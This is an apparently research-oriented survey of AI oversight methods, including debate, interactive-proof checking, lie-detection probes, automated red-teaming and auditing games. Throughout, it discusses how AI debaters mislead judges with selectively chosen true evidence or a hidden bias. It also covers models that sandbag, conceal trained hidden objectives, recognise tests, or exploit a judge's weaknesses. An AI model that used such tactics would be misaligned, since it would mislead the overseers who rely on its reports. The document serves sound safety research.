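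Later work looked for firmer guarantees. In 2025, Hammond and Adam-Day studied when the stable outcomes of such games correspond to valid proof systems. The same year, Amit and colleagues developed Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, human-written verifier checks each answer during use by querying the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that the limit on accepting false answers has to hold against every possible prover, while the model's success at proving true answers is an average over typical questions. A user can therefore rely on the answers that pass, but the model will sometimes fail to prove a correct one.

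### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

Giving people a way to check does not guarantee that they will check well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people knew that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered 75% of the questions correctly.

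In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about them and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The AI's accuracy was 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. The conversation multiplied the odds that people gave the AI's answer by about 4.5 on average when the AI was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

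Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were more accurate on the questions that the AI got wrong. The second result supports one of the hopes behind debate, although the researchers had not planned that comparison and neither argument replied to the other.

In 72 cases, participants reached the right answer even though GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in what it said or pieced the answer together by asking several questions. They would find fewer contradictions in a stronger model that was consistently wrong.

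The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. In it, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone first read GPT-4's answer and its argument. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could look up to test its answer.

The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. Another ten people, who did the research without any AI help, scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

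More worryingly, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of those promised $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any claim in the AI's argument may have made people more confident, even if the claim had no bearing on which answer was right.

One of the Lojban questions shows how easily this can happen. It asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 began by explaining the words for "At the funeral, I", and included looking them up in its list of suggested checks. Both options start with those words, so a judge who confirms them learns that GPT-4 is right about something, but not which option to choose. The useful check is to look up the one word that differs between the options. A protocol could therefore require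 every suggested check to come with a prediction of what the judge would find if the other answer were right.

The experiment does not prove that confirmation bias caused the rise in confidence. The questions were hard, and online research may have misled people whatever they believed beforehand. The group without AI help was no more accurate overall, which fits that possibility. The models are also old, and nobody had trained them to persuade these judges. Roger argued in 2024 that a fair test should include such training, because a developer who rewards a model for winning approval will end up with a more convincing one. Recchia and colleagues agree that this would make the test harder, but point out that it is already difficult to pass without the training.

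Better explanations can make the problem worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

### Persuasive style in a debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether having an opponent protects the judge from this kind of persuasion. Language models debated who committed the crime in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often suspected. Each side gave an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal, and could use only facts from the story.

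The researchers then rewrote one side's argument or rebuttal, or both, to exploit a known bias. Some versions repeated early information to anchor the judge's view, and others were longer, used more jargon or contained logical fallacies. The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged. This gave them 64 manipulated debates in addition to the four originals, and 369 people each judged one debate.

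The manipulation moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so an honest debater could gain from it too. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of an average piece of rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues tested every manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. But debate training also selects for whatever works on the judge, over many thousands of debates. The opponents in this experiment also had a disadvantage that a trained opponent would not have. The researchers rewrote the manipulated speeches after the opponents' speeches were fixed, so the opponents could not point out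 the jargon or fallacies in them.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so part of the difference may be that two of the mysteries were easier. A developer could easily settle this by running each debate in both orders, which would also cancel out any advantage from going first.

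The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdicts, so those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. This correlation does not show that telling judges to focus on physical evidence would help, but it would be easy to try.

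### True statements, chosen to suggest something else

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland et al., September 2026) argues that a debater can influence what else the judge comes to believe, even if the judge resists all these biases, every statement in the debate is true, and the verdict is correct.

Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and many true arguments would show this. A debater who also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can present photographs of rust and leave out the evidence of a design fault. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms an opinion about maintenance that nobody debated.

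An agent has the same freedom when the judge asks for a single example. Suppose 40 harmful prompts get past the filter, 30 in Welsh and 10 in English. An agent that picks one at random will show the judge a Welsh prompt three times out of four, but an agent that wants the judge to overlook the problem with Welsh can always show an English one and still answer correctly.

Holland and colleagues make the argument precise for the doubly-efficient form of debate. Alice reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and Bob can challenge a report that looks wrong. Small differences have to go unpunished, because both players estimate the probabilities from samples. Alice can therefore add a tiny amount Δ to every report if some hidden statement is true, and subtract it if the statement is false. Over *T* steps, the transcript reveals an amount of information about the hidden statement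 that is at least proportional to

*h* × min(1, Δ²*T*),

where *h* is how uncertain the statement was to begin with, measured in bits. It works like a slightly biased coin, where one toss tells an observer almost nothing but enough tosses reveal the bias.

The theorem guarantees that Alice's chance of winning hardly changes if Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is at least 150. This makes the largest safe Δ about 1/2,400. At that Δ, the debate would need about 2,400², or 5.8 million, steps for Δ²*T* to reach 1. That length is plausible for a computation but not for a transcript that a person reads. When people are the debaters or the judges, the choice of which evidence to show seems a much bigger problem than a tiny bias in a million probabilities.

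The proposed remedy lets Bob also challenge the average error over the last *W* steps. Averaging cancels most of the random error but leaves any consistent bias, so a window of 10,000 steps can expose a bias 100 times smaller than a single step can. If Alice's Δ is at least 1/(*d*√*W*), she wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least three in five. The judge has to do more work to examine the longer window.

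This works because each step has a correct probability to compare with the report. The bridge example has no correct number of rust photographs, so a developer would need some standard for a fair selection, such as drawing the evidence at random from the inspection file or letting Bob add what Alice left out. The measure also does not distinguish manipulation from useful information. If poor maintenance really did damage the bridge, the judge may be better off knowing it.

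### Accepting a claim only when it passes checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also from September 2026, describes a protocol that partly answers Holland and colleagues, though the paper was not written as a response to them. The judge may ask the AI anything, and the AI may frame its replies in any way, but only passed checks count towards acceptance.

A check counts if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI does. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person does so. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

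*q*′ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The judge starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by *q*′ after every passed check. If any check fails, the judge rejects the claim. If the judge accepts only when the value reaches 1/*δ*, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most *δ*. For a 5% limit, the value has to reach 20.

Suppose the agent claims that its log covers every prompt in the test set, and the judge wants to detect when at least a tenth of them are missing. The judge draws a prompt at random and looks for it in the log. If at least a tenth are missing, the claim passes this check at most 90% of the time. A judge who never makes a mistake therefore needs 29 passed checks to bring the chance of such a claim passing them all below 1 in 20.

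Now suppose the judge does each check correctly 95% of the time. It takes 31 checks to reach 20, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all of them is only 0.95³¹, or about 20%. If the judge is right 99% of the time, 29 checks are enough and the guarantee rises to about 75%. These are worst cases, because not every mistake would lead the judge to reject a true claim. Even so, the guarantee depends heavily on the judge's accuracy at a dull, repetitive task.

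Random checks are also poor at finding a single error. If just one of the 1,000 steps in an argument is wrong, the judge needs 2,995 random checks to meet the same 5% limit, about three times as many as checking every step once. The protocol therefore does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It works best when there is a test that false claims often fail.

One such test checks the multiplication of matrices, or tables of numbers. The judge multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time. In a worked example, a judge who runs five of these tests accepts a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true claim at least 91% of the time. Doing the whole multiplication by hand with the same total effort gives 6.2% and 94%, which misses the 5% target for false acceptance. This comparison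 depends on assumptions about how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet the targets for both false and true claims.

The judge can still follow up suspicions that arise in the conversation. The protocol keeps its guarantee by mixing these questions with random checks and counting only the random ones. If half of the judge's questions about the log are random draws, a judge who makes no mistakes needs 59 passed checks instead of 29. Even if the AI steers the conversation, a false claim is then no more likely to pass than the bound allows.

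This protects the verdict from framing, but it does not fully answer Holland and colleagues, whose debater never needed the judge to reach a wrong verdict. A judge could accept, on properly passed checks, that the bridge is unsafe and still come away believing that poor maintenance caused the damage. The natural extension is to treat that belief as a separate claim and let nobody act on it until it has passed its own checks. The judge would then have to notice which beliefs came from checks and which came from the conversation, and the experiments on bias give little reason to expect that people will do this unaided.

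There is also no evidence yet of how people perform under this protocol. In the paper's simulations, one language model questioned another, and whether the accepted answers were more accurate than the rest depended on the task and the pair of models. A 2020 result from Saunders and colleagues is discouraging. When each judge assessed a single step of an argument, the judgments varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

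### Giving a critic evidence from inside the model

A critic that suspects the agent is lying might support the accusation with internal evidence, as Hubinger's debaters do. It could use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, defined as statements the model believes to be false.

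To train such a probe, researchers need examples where they know what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a knowing falsehood. The conversation itself shows what is true. For example, a tool might report that a test failed, and the model then says that it passed. For later evaluations, they instead established what a model believed either by asking it the same question without any pressure to lie or by using a model whose training had given it a known goal.

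The researchers can apply the probe to follow-up questions as well as to the model's existing statements. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the transcript, fill in "Yes" as the model's answer instead of letting the model choose, and record the probe's score. They then do the same with "No" and compare the two scores.

Researchers first tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task while doing ordinary work. In one set of tests, the best probes reached 98.7% AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad action scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions reached 97.7%. The gap was larger at a strict threshold, where both methods raised false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a monitor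 built on another large model.

The probes also worked where no reader could tell truth from lies by the text alone. Researchers had trained eight models to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, so two models could give the same denial, truthfully in one case and falsely in the other. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the models, 81% and 83% on two more, and 63% on the last. Guessing would score 50%. This is more encouraging than the result of Karvonen and colleagues, whose tools for reading activations gave no improvement over the transcript alone. The two results are compatible, because recognising a lie is a narrower task than predicting how a model will respond to a change in its prompt.

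Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test their probes in a debate, but in the filter example, the critic could run the probe on each claim in the agent's report. If the claim "I tested every prompt" scored high, the critic could show the score to the judge. The judge would need to know how often the probe raises false alarms.

On one of the hidden-goal models, the probe caught 94% of lies and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. At those rates, if one claim in 100 is a lie, only about 32% of the flagged claims are lies. The critic can also choose which scores to show. In a report of 50 honest claims, the chance that the probe flags at least one is about 64%, if the errors are independent. A critic who showed only that claim would give the judge strong-looking evidence against an honest agent. The protocol should therefore fix in advance which claims the probe will examine, and give the judge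 all the scores.

A low score does not guarantee that a statement is true either. If the agent misread the log and believes what it wrote, the probe has nothing to detect. The researchers also did not try to detect statements that are misleading but true, so the debater who shows only photographs of rust would pass. Probes would also face the problem Hubinger raised about debaters who have to defend answers they do not believe.

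The judge cannot read activations, so an outside evaluator with access to the weights would have to verify the evidence. The evaluator could rerun the transcript and confirm the score the critic reported. It could also measure the probe's error rates on claims by the same agent that are already known to be true or false, such as statements about logs that the evaluator wrote. The accused agent should have the same access as the critic, so that it can show the judge honest statements that score just as high. If the agent is also trained on the verdicts, the evaluator would have to repeat these measurements, since the agent may learn to evade detection by the probe.

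Often the judge would not need to trust the probe. The critic can use a high score on "I tested every prompt" to decide where to look. If the critic then finds two different prompt counts in the log, the judge can compare them directly and ignore the score.

This is not possible when the accusation concerns a hidden goal that has left no trace in the log. The judge then has to rely on how the probe performed on other models, and even for those the truth can be uncertain. The model on which the probe scored 63% had been trained to do badly at maths on purpose and to deny it. The researchers concluded that the probe was probably right and the label wrong, because the model did not seem to believe it had this goal. When they showed the model an example of the behaviour, the probe's score rose to 93%. Another model lied about its goal only to business customers. When a free user asked, it gave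 the same denial but the probe caught just 2% of cases, so an evaluator who tested only with free users would have found almost nothing. The model may have behaved as if it had no such goal in that setting.

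## Adding red-teaming of the model and of the oversight itself

An evaluator could catch the model that lied only to business customers by posing as a business customer, but someone has to think of trying it. The red team's job is to find situations like this, and the fault it finds may lie outside the model. In the filter example, the agent might fake a result, or the judge might approve a fake one. A false report could also get through without anyone making an obvious mistake, for instance if two debates each covered half of the log and no one compared the halves. A red team therefore needs different instructions for testing the model, the judge and the protocol as a whole.

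| Target | Red team's goal | Access it needs | What counts as success | Who repairs the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervised model | Find a situation in which the model behaves badly | Unlimited conversation, and preferably the weights and training data | Bad behaviour that others can reproduce and a checker confirms | The people who train the model |
| The judge | Win approval for work known to be wrong | As many verdicts as a training run would provide | A kind of mistake that the judge makes repeatedly | Whoever trains the judge or writes its instructions |
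| The whole protocol | Get a false answer through every step | The full rules, and control of the dishonest player | A false answer that wins reliably | Whoever designs the rules |

Fixing the wrong component can hide a fault. If the agent fools the judge by praising its own work, the developer can train the agent to stop, but the judge will be as easy to fool as before.

### Searching for a behaviour and checking that it occurred

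Because misbehaviour is usually easier to confirm than to find, a developer can automate the search by rewarding a second model for every confirmed find. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained such a model, which they call an investigator. The work came partly from Transluce, and it had four steps:

1. The researchers gave the target model ordinary prompts and recorded its responses.
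2. They trained the investigator on these pairs in reverse, so that it learned to guess the prompt from the response.
3. They asked the investigator for several prompts that might produce a chosen response, and trained it to prefer the ones that made that response more probable.
4. They repeated the third step, with a penalty for the kinds of prompt that the investigator had already found.

Without the penalty, the investigator tended to settle on a single trick, such as asking the target to repeat the desired text. The full objective is to maximise

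*R* + *β*₁*H* − *β*₂*C*,

where *R* measures how probable the prompts make the chosen response, *H* measures how varied the prompts are, and *C* measures how unlike ordinary text they are. The weights *β*₁ and *β*₂ determine how much variety and fluency matter. The last term is there because some other search methods produce gibberish, which is easy for a developer to detect and block.

The red team is often looking for a type of behaviour rather than an exact text. In that case, a verifier model reads each response and estimates whether it fits a written description of the behaviour. Using this approach, the investigators made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, hallucinate 85% of the time.

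Very rare behaviours are harder to search for because the investigator almost never earns a reward. If the target misbehaves once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of containing an example. Schwettmann describes the propensity bound, which uses samples from a separate model to calculate a minimum probability that the target shows the behaviour. The investigator can then earn a reward for making an extremely unlikely response somewhat more likely.

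*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to find over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six models with public weights. Some appeared in about 1% of responses and others nearly every time. A judge model scored each response using a list of yes/no questions. The search often exploited gaps in this list, so it exposed faults in the judge as well as in the models being tested. The first list for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. To fix these faults, people labelled the transcripts and a language model revised the questions until the judge's answers consistently matched the labels.

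Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool for testing models in longer interactions. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as an investment firm about to make its AI adviser push risky products. An auditor model then plays the people involved, invents the files and tools, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts on 36 qualities. Early auditors asked leading questions, and some badgered the target model until it did something bad, which is weak evidence of what it would do unprompted.

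The auditor and the judge are language models, so they have biases too. Anthropic tested five models as auditor and judge in every combination and found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. It recommends using the scores to compare models, not as absolute measurements.

### Auditing games

These tools find plenty of bad behaviour, but the results don't show what the search missed. An auditing game helps with this by testing the search on a known fault. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other teams investigate without knowing what it is.

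In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes how they used an exploitable reward model for this. They also trained the model to conceal its objective. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

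People cannot replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded 42% of the time. For comparison, four independent attempts with a 13% success rate would include at least one success about 43% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas.

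Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning the game. In one run, an agent suspected from evidence in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by asking the model questions. The success rates may be inflated, though, because Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game.

Other auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test to hide an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours. To win, they had to give each sandbagging model at least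 a 90% chance of sandbagging and each harmless model at most a 50% chance, and support their accusations with evidence a referee could follow.

They classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one of the two sandbagging models, missing the other and accusing all three harmless ones. Calling every model harmless would have classified three correctly. A probe for deception reacted correctly to one of the sandbagging models, but it also reacted to the double negatives. A critic using such a probe could accuse an honest agent because of its writing style.

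The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two out of five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they cannot tell whether there was any. They warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than the password kind. The game also had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors would fail in general.

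### Which tools help an auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison much larger. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right.

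| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation, and choosing the first words of the model's reply | About 35% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts and openings | 51.6% |
| Ordinary conversation, and having the model continue raw text, with a second model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |

The investigator often used a tool poorly or not at all. It did not use the basic text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. But the same technique became the most successful of all when a second model did the tedious work of writing varied inputs.

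Tools for reading or changing activations helped on only some models. On the easiest group, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the success rate was about 3.5 to 4 percentage points lower with the tools than with ordinary conversation. One tool meant to make the model more honest led it to admit to faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

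Often the difficulty was getting from evidence to the right hypothesis. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. An interpretability tool showed activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem when their tools' outputs mentioned a cause and its effect without connecting them.

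There are several reasons not to read the success rates as estimates of how well an audit would work on a new model. The investigator knew that each model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment does not measure false accusations, which were the main problem in the sandbagging game. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that planting a behaviour by narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. On the other hand, the test models may be harder to audit than ordinary models, which are not trained specifically to resist auditors. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. A developer should probably test its auditors on models made in several ways, since the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

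### Why a judge can pass ordinary tests and fail in training

The simplest attack on a judge is to send it work that the red team knows is wrong. If the judge is a program, a tool can also check its code for mistakes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, which uses a language model to audit tests for AI agents. It looks for contradictions between the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring script and the computer environment. For example, a script might require a file format that the instructions never mention, and so fail agents that did everything right. BenchGuard does not cover tasks that lack a deterministic check, so it could examine the script that counts harmful replies in the filter report but not a judge's opinion of whether the report is misleading.

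A fixed judge may do well on all these tests and still be unsafe to train against. Suppose a certain phrase makes the judge approve wrong solutions, and the agent happens to use it in one solution out of 10,000. A red team that reads 500 solutions has a 95% chance of never seeing the phrase. A training run of a million solutions will contain it about 100 times, and each undeserved reward makes the agent more likely to use it again. Something similar presumably happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the answerer learned to praise its own work.

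The red team should therefore be allowed to search for the judge's weaknesses as hard as training does. One method that takes fairly little compute is to sample thousands of answers to questions with known answers and read the wrong ones that the judge scores highest. Another, which takes more compute, is to train a separate model against the judge for a while and see what it learns. After the developer repairs the judge, the red team should repeat the attack with a newly trained attacker, because the previous one learned to exploit only the earlier weaknesses.

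### Trying to break a debate

For the protocol as a whole, the best description of the process is still Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, which reports work at OpenAI in late 2019. People played the debaters, and the researchers repeated a loop:

1. Run debates and see whether judges reach the right answer.
2. If they do so reliably, try harder to make them fail, with more debates, harder questions, outside attackers or a cash prize.
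3. If they fail, state the problem precisely, with examples or a theoretical description.
4. Change the rules to remove the problem, and run debates again.

Most of the questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The debaters understood the answers well, but intelligent judges often got them wrong. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other had to defend a clearly worse one. Judges were meant to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

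In the early debates, which had few rules, the dishonest debater dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. In response, the researchers made each round focus on one claim from the previous round. The dishonest debater then exploited the ambiguity of short claims. In the puzzle about melting ice, "the iceberg" could include the air bubble or not, and the debater used whichever meaning suited the current objection. The researchers then added cross-examination, which Hubinger later adopted. In theory, cross-examination also extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which is thought to be a larger class.

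The next failure was the obfuscated argument. Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was confident that the dishonest argument was wrong, because its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she could not find the faulty step. The loop had no fix for this at the time. Prover-estimator debate, introduced about five years later, tries to provide one.

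### Why one debater has to defend a wrong answer

In ordinary use, most of the agent's answers may be right, so a judge who approves everything can look accurate. Assigning the agent a wrong answer to defend removes this problem and lets researchers test whether deception would work without knowing whether an AI would attempt it. If honesty wins more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, a debater who cares only about winning does best by being honest. Barnes and colleagues made the test harsher by letting the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection the next round would cover.

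The test is only as hard as the person or model playing the dishonest debater can make it. Barnes and colleagues doubted that success against people would show that the rules work against superhuman debaters. The dishonest debater may also be assigned a wrong answer that is unusually hard to defend, whereas a trained agent could pick the easiest one. Letting the dishonest debater choose from all the wrong answers would be better.

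As with the random checks of the log, judges must be right in 29 debates in a row for a developer to be 95% confident that they are right more than 90% of the time.

The experiments also differed from training in that judges could assume one debater was completely honest. In training, both debaters may be lying, and Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who recognises only complete honesty would not reward a debater for lying less. The debaters might then never learn the honest strategy, even if it would win.

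Another way to combine red-teaming and debate is to use debate to find and correct unsafe answers. In *RedDebate* (Asad et al., 2025), several language models answer prompts from safety tests, criticise one another's answers and revise their own. They can also store what they learned for later prompts. This can make the answers safer, but it provides little evidence that debate can supervise a stronger system, because the models are peers and no weaker judge has to decide which of two opponents is right.

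### What an unsuccessful search shows

Kaur's calculation of how far to trust a clean result depends on *q*₁, the probability that a campaign finds harm when the model is unsafe. It helps to divide this into parts:

*q*₁ = *c* × *s* × (1 − *a*).

*c* is the probability that the team's scenarios include the kind in which the model misbehaves, *s* is the probability that the team then finds the misbehaviour, and *a* is the probability that the model recognises the tests and therefore behaves well. With *c* = 0.6, *s* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.3, *q*₁ is about 0.38. If the team raises no false alarms, a campaign that finds no misbehaviour multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.62. A team that had measured only *s*, using planted faults of a kind it was looking for, would have multiplied the odds by 0.1.

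Repeating the same campaign would not help much. Even if the team repeated it until they were certain to find any fault it could reach, the multiplier would only fall to 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. To lower it further, the team needs different scenarios, or tests that the model is less likely to recognise.

The choice of scenarios made a clear difference in *AuditBench*. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios, which are largely about high-stakes sabotage, its success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. With the transcripts, it more often noticed that a model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less often found a hidden concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60).

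The red team's skill can matter just as much. *BLOOM-WILT* reports that a better search method raised the average presence of a harmful behaviour in one small model's responses from 51% to 100%. It also beat every other method in the comparison when all were given the same computing power. A null result from one of the weaker methods would have been better evidence of that method's limits than of the model's safety.

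Running many tests does not rule out rare failures either. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in a mental health crisis, across dozens of models. If 50,000 conversations with a single model had produced no failures, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 17,000. A service with ten million such conversations a day could still have up to about 600 failures daily.

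This calculation also assumes that the simulated users resemble real ones. To make them more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, though not the chats themselves. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for whole categories of request that lead to bad behaviour. A category such as "questions about a relative's medicine" is much more likely to come up in real use than one finely tuned prompt.

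Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies in its own audits, because the audits deliberately looked for failures and often adapted the details to particular models. A developer who needs a rate can use a separate tool such as *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which measures how often a specified behaviour occurs across automatically generated scenarios, though the rate applies only to those scenarios.

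If a model can recognise tests, a clean result is harder to interpret, because the model may behave well only when tested. Anthropic suspected this of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and expected its scores for behaviours tested in extreme scenarios, such as self-preservation, to be slight underestimates. Artificial scenarios can also make a model look worse than it is. In some of Petri's tests, models tried to report their employer for supposed wrongdoing that was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, apparently because the scenario resembled a whistleblowing story.

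Human judges can also recognise tests. If the overseers know that this week's reports contain planted errors, they will probably read them more carefully than usual. The red team should therefore mix its false reports into the ordinary work over a long period and withdraw each one before anybody acts on it.

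## Assigning the roles in one protocol, and where they conflict

Planted false reports test the judges only if the judges cannot tell which ones are planted, so somebody has to decide who may know. A combined protocol needs many such decisions, and the published proposals leave most of them open. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the research organisation SaferAI. According to the analysis, gaps in oversight often come from everyday decisions that each seem sensible, such as adding one more exception to a permission rule. A written specification makes it harder for a protocol to change in this way unnoticed.

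### The claim under review

"The filter works" is too vague to debate, because each side can give "works" a different meaning. A better claim includes the test set and the counts, so a judge can check it against the log. For example, on a fixed set of 1,000 hostile prompts, 80 harmful replies reached the user without the filter and 10 with it.

A claim this narrow leaves out things the company needs to know, such as how many harmless replies the filter blocks. A broad claim like "the filter is ready for customers" covers them but lets a skilled debater argue about what "ready" means. A list of narrow claims seems better than either, as long as the overseers write it, because an agent could include only the claims it can defend.

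The list should also be short. If debates wrongly reject 5% of true claims and the errors are independent, a true report with five claims fails about 23% of the time.

The reason the agent wrote "1%" needs a separate entry, because it calls for a different test.

### Which model fills each role

The protocol needs an agent to write the report, a critic, a tester for the explanations, a red team and a judge. Using one model for all five, with different prompts, takes the least memory. Kenton and colleagues used one model for their answerer and critic, which keeps the critic about as capable as the answerer while both improve. The two roles may interfere with each other's learning because they share weights, but separate weights would take twice as much memory.

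Kenton and colleagues consider the previous generation of the model a natural choice of judge. The developer has had more time to study that model, but its architecture and training data are similar to the new one's, so the judge may overlook the same mistakes.

Using a different company's model reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble the judges' own.

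A developer should therefore choose the second checker by which errors it catches, not only by how many. Suppose the critic misses 20 out of 100 known false reports. Model B misses 30 of the 100, but only 8 of the critic's 20. Model C misses 15 of the 100, but 14 of them are among the critic's 20. Although C catches more false reports by itself, B is the better partner for the critic, because the critic and B together miss 8 false reports, while the critic and C together miss 14.

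The choice of agent also affects how difficult the other roles are. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The longer reasoning takes more computing power, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

### What overlapping errors cost

In an illustrative batch of 1,000 reports, 100 are false. Debate catches 80 of them. A test of the explanations catches half of the remaining 20, and a red team catches half of the 10 still left, so 5 get through.

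Now suppose that the two later checks have much the same blind spots as the critic, and each catches only a tenth of the false reports that reach it. The number that get through is

20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2.

The later checks might look equally good in both cases if the developer tested them on ordinary false reports. They differ on the false reports that debate missed, which are the ones that matter here.

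Each check also flags some true reports. If each independently flags 5% of the 900 true ones, the number that at least one check flags is

900 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 128.

| | Debate alone | Later checks catch half | Later checks catch a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports accepted | 20 | 5 | About 16 |
| True reports flagged | 45 | About 128 | About 128 |
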